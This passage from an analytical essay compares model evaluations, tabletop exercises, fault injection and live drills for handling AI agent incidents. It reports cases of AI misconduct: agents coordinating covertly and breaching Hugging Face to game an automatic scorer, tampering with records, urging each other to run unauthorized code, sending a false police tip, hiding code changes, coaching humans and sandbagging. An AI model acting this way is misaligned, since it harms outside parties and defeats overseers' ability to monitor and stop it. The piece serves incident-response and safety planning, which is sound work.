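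But by then OpenAI knew what to look for and had adjusted its monitoring to find it. An evaluation written in April might have tested agents one at a time, in which case it would not have shown them leaving messages for each other. METR and Redwood counted 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

An evaluator also needs to understand what the agents are trying to do. OpenAI emphasizes that the agents were looking for answers to their tasks. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents, which could already produce the answers, attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. A test that looked only for stolen answers could miss an agent that tampers with its own records to fool a scorer.

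### What only people could have revealed

Even a perfect measurement of these tendencies would not have shown that on-call staff would see the activity and let it continue, that the people leading the response in July would not hear what a team had observed in May, or that OpenAI would learn of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face.

OpenAI's planned changes to its incident response address these problems. It is deciding which behaviors staff must escalate, whom they must tell, which teams must join the response, and who may pause an activity or approve resuming it. The behaviors to escalate include unauthorized coordination between agents, which responders had seen on June 27. None of these changes affects the model, so testing the model again can't show whether they work. OpenAI's list of changes does not mention rehearsing them.

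OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but staff received an alert two weeks before the breach and left the agents running. The 30-minute rule OpenAI has since adopted would have pointed to a different decision on June 27, because the responders knew the alert was real.

The rule would have been harder to apply on July 19. The alert that day concerned unusual use of credentials, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later. Someone told to pause "the relevant activity" has to know which activity that is. An organizer could test this by giving responders an alert that names a credential but not the evaluation, then timing how long they take to stop the right runs. On July 19, staff would have had to stop the runs within two hours and 40 minutes to act before the agents obtained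 the credentials for those 956 secrets.

A tabletop exercise could test the decision to restart. The players would get a convincing report that engineers have fixed the flaw, while one person outside the room knows that agents have been exchanging messages for weeks. The facilitator would record whether anyone asks, before approving the restart, what else the agents have done.

### Would an exercise have caught it?

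Nobody can tell whether safety drills would have prevented the break-in, although OpenAI had given them a lower priority in 2025. The exercises above are easy to design now because everyone knows what happened. Before July, a planner with the same afternoon available might reasonably have chosen to rehearse the theft of a model or a dangerous jailbreak instead.

To write a scenario about agents leaving each other messages, a planner would also have needed to know that agents did this, but the people who knew were those whose observations had not reached the incident's leaders. The communication failure that an exercise should have exposed could therefore have kept the planner from writing the right scenario.

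Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose staff notice 200 odd things a month, of which 199 are harmless and one precedes a serious incident. Pausing for 30 minutes each time would stop work for 100 hours a month, which may be worthwhile for a hacking test but not for a service with customers waiting.

A more general exercise would not have depended on guessing what agents would do. An organizer could give an engineer a strange log entry and record when, if ever, the head of incident response hears about it. This would work equally well whether the cause was a bug, a thief or a misaligned agent. That is the best argument that an exercise might have helped, although the company would still have had to fix the problems it found, and many organizations fail to do so after real exercises.

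### Anthropic's incidents and METR's review

Anthropic's models also reached real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. No evaluation of the model would reveal that misunderstanding, but someone could detect the connection in a minute by trying to open a harmless outside web page from inside the environment. A tabletop exercise with both companies could settle who is responsible for that check.

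The models' behavior was a separate problem, which Anthropic judged misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what they had done. A company that had prepared only for another swarm like OpenAI's would be looking for the wrong signs.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported more cases from its evaluations and internal use, including a false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. The model had been told to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and several other actions, but they "did not rule out form submissions," according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide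 Tip* (2026). In another case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence," meaning the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. OpenAI uses the same word when its agents don't give up. Evaluators can measure persistence by giving a model tasks it can't complete properly and counting how often it stops.

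Tests of the model can't show why the tip went unnoticed. In Bot Mutiny, the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and objected to a two-month delay "in detecting and reporting it." An exercise should time detection and reporting separately because they need different fixes. If monitoring missed the tip, Anthropic needs better monitoring, but if someone found it and waited for approval to call the police, Anthropic needs a faster approval process.

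Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Engineers could test the monitoring by planting harmless imitations, such as a form submitted to a dummy police site, and counting how many it catches and how many a person then acts on.

A similar test might have helped with one of Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous activity. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company overlooked a gap in a classifier for eleven months and revised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk as a result. Planting a request every week could have exposed the gap much sooner, if the requests were of the kind the classifier was missing.

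Outside reviewers have mostly examined the models and the arguments about them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it removed nothing.

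Safety that depends on a model's limited capability can disappear with the next model. METR researchers think capabilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

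If a model is too weak to do serious damage, a company can survive poor monitoring and a confused chain of command. As the model becomes more capable, the company relies more on the model not trying to cause harm and on people stopping it if it does. Reviewing a written report provides little evidence about whether people would stop it. Since October, METR has had much better access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares to an employee's. METR could use that access to watch a drill.

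### Six questions and four methods

Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* reports advice that Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, gave security leaders after the break-in. He said they should warn their boards about what is coming, and be able to answer whether they can spot an AI at work inside their network and whether they can shut it down fast. Both questions are about the organization. The table adds four more and compares how well each method answers them.

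| Question | Model-level evaluation | Tabletop exercise | Fault injection | Live drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model do it? | Yes, unless it hides the ability | No | Partly | No |
| Will it? | Partly | No | Only under the chosen fault | No |
| Will anyone notice? | No | Barely | Yes, for automatic alarms | Yes, if unannounced |
| Who may stop it? | No | Yes, on paper | No | Yes, in practice |
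| Can work go on? | No | By estimate | Yes, for software | Yes, for people too |
| Who must be told? | No | Yes | No | Only whether they answer |

**Can the model do it?** Evaluators can find out by giving the model hard tasks and seeing which it completes, unless it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), which the investigators in the auditing game struggled to detect. Fault injection partly answers the question because it runs the model with the company's own tools. If a missing file leads the agent to open a payroll folder, the engineers learn that it can, though they weren't testing for that.

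An evaluation can only partly show whether the model will misbehave, because test conditions never quite match real use. The model may recognize that it is being tested, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own risk assessment. Tests can also easily miss rare behavior. Even after 500 clean test runs, the insurer's agent, which handles 4,000 requests a day, could still misbehave about 24 times a day. Fault injection has the same problems and covers only the faults that engineers thought of.

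A tabletop exercise barely tests whether anyone will notice a problem, because the facilitator tells the players that something is wrong. It can still reveal that a customer's complaint would go to a department that doesn't know the AI agent exists. Fault injection shows whether an alarm goes off, but judging whether the alarm is useful requires seeing how a person responds to it. A game day combines fault injection with people's responses, so it belongs in both of the last columns.

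The two entries for **who may stop it** differ because it is easier to find out who has the authority to stop the agent on paper than who can use it in practice. In a tabletop exercise, the duty manager only says that she would suspend the agent, while in a live drill she has to do it at 3 a.m. with the head of sales asking her to wait.

Exercises can show whether work can continue without the AI agent. Engineers can turn off the agent on a duplicate system and see which other software stops, but they need employees to do the work to find out how many claims a tired person can process by hand and whether the forms are still correct.

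A tabletop exercise is the best way to work out **who must be told**, because the lawyer, the press officer and the engineer can compare what they know with the reporting deadlines. A drill also shows whether the contact picks up the phone. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw within a day of opening the July 5 incident, so it could notify outsiders quickly when it knew whom to notify. It took longer to notify Hugging Face because it didn't know its agents were there.

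### The case for testing the model

The table could equally support an argument against exercises. The four "no" entries under model-level evaluation are about what happens after a model misbehaves. They matter little if the model never misbehaves, and exercises can't show how likely it is to do so.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. The number of harmful actions that nobody stops in time is

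*N* × *p* × *m*,

where *N* is the number of tasks, *p* is the share in which the model does something harmful, and *m* is the share of those cases that people miss or stop too late. Suppose the insurer's agent handles 4,000 requests a day, acts harmfully in one out of 1,000, and gets away with it half the time. That makes two unstopped harmful actions a day. Excellent drills might reduce *m* from 50% to 10%, leaving 0.4 a day, or two every five days. A model or a set of instructions that made harmful actions 100 times rarer would leave 0.02 a day, or one every 50 days, even if the staff never practiced.

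OpenAI's experiments suggest that a hundredfold reduction is possible in at least one setting. Few companies could improve their staff's response that much. Evaluators can also repeat a test thousands of times, compare models, and reject a dangerous one before anyone uses it. An organization can hold perhaps a few serious exercises a year, each with a different mix of people.

A company that only holds exercises doesn't know *p*. It might learn that it stops 90% of harmful actions without knowing whether the remaining 10% amounts to one a year or one an hour. Its managers might also keep using an unreliable model because the drills went well.

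Multiplying the numbers assumes that *p* and *m* are independent, and they may not be. A more capable model might misbehave less often but hide it better when it does. If the insurer measured *m* with a clumsy stand-in script, it would probably underestimate how many of a capable agent's actions it would miss. The insurer should measure both again whenever it changes models.

Exercises can also teach the wrong response if planners base them on outdated ideas about AI. A planner in 2025 might have written a scenario about a single rogue agent that lies to its operators to avoid shutdown. The players would learn to question what it told them, revoke its credentials and consider the incident over. But in July 2026, hundreds of agents were trying to pass a test and shared what they had found. On July 5, OpenAI's responders revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which would have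 been a good response to a single intruder, but they lost control again within three days.

After July, planners may also make the opposite mistake and put a swarm of expert hackers in every scenario. An ordinary company's agent is much more likely to have narrow permissions and a dull task, and sending the false police tip required only a web form. Planners should ask what recent evaluations show about the model their company uses, with its actual instructions and permissions.

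### How each can improve the other

Evaluation results can supply the injects. In one set of case studies, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabeling a transcript and coaching a person who acts for the agent. The studies are meant to help developers measure similar failures, but a planner at the insurer could also base injects on them.

| Behavior in the tests | Possible inject at the insurer | What the exercise measures |
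|---|---|---|
| Altered records | A customer's copy of a claim has a different date from the insurer's | Whether staff check a backup before they blame the customer |
| Hidden code change | An update to the claims software contains a change that its description omits | Whether the reviewer reads the update or only the description |
| Mislabeled transcript | The record of a disputed payment is in a folder of practice runs | Whether investigators look beyond the obvious folder |
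| Coached human | Two employees request wider permissions for the agent in almost the same words | Whether the manager asks where the wording came from |

Transcripts of test runs are especially useful to exercise planners because they contain the agent's own explanations. Lies that planners invent for the agent tend to be easy for players to spot, whereas a real model's false explanation may be polite, detailed and mostly true. Transcripts also show how quickly the agent acted, so planners can set a realistic pace for the exercise.

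Planners who choose only the most dramatic transcripts risk preparing staff for rare problems and neglecting common ones. If a model altered records in two runs out of 1,000 and misread its instructions in 60, exercises that covered only altered records would miss the more common problem. Planners could draw scenarios at random from all the runs that evaluators marked as harmful, then add one rare but severe case.

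Exercise findings can suggest new evaluations. If every group of players asks the agent for a summary of what it has done, evaluators can test how often the model's summaries leave out its own mistakes. If players plan to switch to an older version of the model, someone should test whether that version has the same fault. If they would stop the agent by sending it a message, evaluators should check whether it obeys, and whether it stays stopped when another agent tells it to continue. During the OpenAI incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, and another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

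Real incidents can become evaluations in the same way. Anthropic took a transcript from one of its security incidents and edited it to give the model stronger signs that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but attacked anyway. Changing one fact and running the model again is a good way to test an explanation, in this case that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fake. A single transcript can't show how common the behavior is.

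The insurer could use both drills and tests to decide how to stop its agent. In the first drill, staff take 40 minutes to stop it. Engineers then inject the same fault 200 times on a duplicate system, and in 180 runs the agent pays its first wrong claim within five minutes. More practice might cut the staff's time to 20 minutes, which would limit the losses but not prevent them. The insurer therefore needs an automatic safeguard that acts before the staff do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The insurer's engineers can test how many wrong payments their own version blocks. The next drill can start with the alert, sent while the person who receives it is asleep.
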